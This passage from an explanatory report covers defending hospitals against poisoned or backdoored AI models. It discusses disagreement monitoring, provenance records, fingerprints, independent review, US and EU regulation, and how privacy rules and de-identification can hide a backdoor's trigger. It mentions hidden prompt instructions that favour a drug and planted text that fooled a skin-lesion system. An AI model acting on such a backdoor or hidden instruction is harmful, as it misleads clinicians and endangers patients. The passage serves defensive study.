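Abtahi and colleagues propose looking for patterns in how models disagree. Their method uses MEDLEY, a framework that Abtahi and Seoane helped develop, which runs several different models on each case and keeps their disagreements visible. The hospital first measures how often the models normally disagree, then looks for an unusual rise in disagreement in one group of patients or one period of time. The researchers note that even expert radiologists disagree on about 3% to 5% of cases.

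The comparison would also include earlier versions of each model. If several vendors' models agree with each other but differ from their older versions, medical practice has probably changed. If one vendor's model differs from all the others, that model deserves investigation.

Nobody has tested whether this method finds poisoned models in practice. Abtahi and colleagues describe all their proposed configurations as theoretical and unvalidated, and say they haven't assessed how much computing the method would need or whether it would be feasible in a clinic. They don't know how many alarms it would raise, or how well staff could tell poisoning from a difficult case.

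Any comparison also fails if both models make the same mistake, as happened when planted text misled both parts of Paul and colleagues' skin-lesion system. Two products may share a flaw because they are built on the same public model. Two companies may have trained on the same poisoned web pages, and in Souly and colleagues' experiment the same number of poisoned documents compromised models of very different sizes. Comparing a model with its older version fails if the older version was already poisoned.

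### Records of where a model came from

Buyers can judge whether two models are independent only if they know how each was made. A useful record lists the public model the developer started from, the data used at each stage of training, and everyone who could change the data or the weights. Abtahi and colleagues say that tracking this history is critical for defending against a poisoned product from a vendor, but that hospital archives often lack such records.

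A developer can also publish a digital fingerprint of the model file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A hospital can compute the fingerprint of its own copy and compare the two to detect whether anyone, including an employee, has replaced or edited the model since its release. The comparison wouldn't reveal poisoning that happened before the developer made the fingerprint.

A model trained in-house can still be compromised. Abtahi and colleagues point out that an insider can poison an internal model just as easily, and that most hospitals have smaller security teams than a large AI company. An in-house model also usually starts from someone else's pretrained model.

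Yang, Jin and colleagues recommend that users be able to see every prompt the system sends to the model. A doctor or pharmacist could then notice a hidden instruction to favour a particular drug, but only if the vendor shows the prompts in full and somebody reads them.

Good records also make recovery faster. If the hospital knows which batch of data contained the poison, it can identify every model trained on that batch and retrain from an earlier copy. That copy could also be the baseline for judging whether the weights are unusually large. If each patient's file includes the version of the model that gave advice, investigators can skip patients treated with a clean version.

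### Decisions that don't depend on the model

Since every detection method can miss a backdoor, hospitals and security teams also need some decisions that the model can't influence. One option is to send a random sample of cases to someone who doesn't see the model's answer. In the invented example of a diagnostic assistant that handles 20,000 cases a day, reviewing 1% would mean 200 reviews a day. The backdoor causes 60 wrong answers a day, so reviewers would see one about every other day. They would also see roughly ten ordinary mistakes a day, so they might take weeks to notice a pattern.

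Fixed rules are often a better use of people's time. A hospital can require an electrocardiogram for every adult with new chest pain, whatever the model suggests. A security team can send every alert about its main patient-record server straight to an analyst, much as the rules in Canale's system did for serious alerts. A poisoned model can't override these rules, although an attacker can still exploit cases they don't cover. Limits on what an agent may do by itself work similarly.

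A team also needs a way to keep working after it switches the model off. If a model normally handles 90% of alerts, the analysts would then have ten times as many to review. They could manage only if the team had decided in advance which alerts to review first and practised doing so. A hospital similarly needs doctors who still read full records often enough to do it quickly. This takes up some of the time the model was supposed to save.

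### What US regulators require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Since 2023, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has required makers of internet-connected devices to plan how they will find and fix security flaws, to provide updates, and to list the software components they use. These duties can cover a device that contains a generative model. But the list need not show what data the model was trained on or who labelled that data.

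Some decision-support software isn't legally a medical device, so these duties don't apply to it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts certain software that advises health professionals. Among other conditions, the software must not analyse medical images and must let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation. This review requirement assumes that a doctor who sees the reasons can recognize bad advice, which is doubtful when a compromised model supplies those reasons.

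According to Abtahi and colleagues, whose review covers policies up to late 2025, FDA guidance on AI devices focuses more on performance drift over time than on deliberate attacks. An FDA draft guidance from January 2025 lists data poisoning as a threat, but such guidance isn't binding. Abtahi and colleagues want regulators to require tests for resistance to poisoning before approval, continued monitoring afterwards, and a system for reporting suspected manipulation.

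None of these device rules cover a model that sorts security alerts, even when a hospital uses it.

### The EU's rule on poisoning

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and "model poisoning", meaning tampering with pretrained components. The article doesn't prescribe a test or an acceptable detection rate.

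This duty doesn't apply yet. The EU amended the Act in 2026 and postponed its high-risk rules. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules will apply in two stages:

- from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include triage of emergency patients
- from 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I

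The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example of a high-risk safety component in a product. The Act also treats safety components of critical infrastructure as high-risk, but its preamble excludes components used only for cybersecurity. Many alert-triage models therefore probably won't count as high-risk under that provision.

Companies also lack most of the technical standards that would help them show compliance. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the others were still in development that month. Until those are ready, a company can't use an official standard to show that its defences against poisoning are adequate.

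### How privacy law can hinder an audit

An audit for poisoning may need to compare many patients' records, which privacy law restricts. In the United States, the health privacy law HIPAA lets hospitals analyse records for their own operations or for research under conditions that can include approval by a review board, removal of identifying details, or a data-use agreement. Abtahi and colleagues say that most institutions nevertheless avoid large-scale searches of identifiable records because they fear breaking the rules. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts both using health data for new purposes and making automated decisions that significantly affect people.

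These limits are most serious when several hospitals share a model, because they need a legal basis and agreements with each other to combine their records and look for a pattern. The problem is worse in federated learning, where hospitals train a model together by sharing changes to its weights but not their patients' data. Nobody can easily inspect the data behind a suspicious change, so one compromised hospital could poison the shared model without the others finding the source.

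Removing identifying details from patient records can also remove a backdoor's trigger. HIPAA's standard method deletes names, most dates and exact ages over 89. If the backdoor responds to a patient's name or admission date, auditors who test the model on de-identified records won't set it off. Each hospital could instead run the audit on full records inside its own systems and share only the number of errors in each group of patients, as long as the groups are large enough that nobody can identify a patient from the counts.
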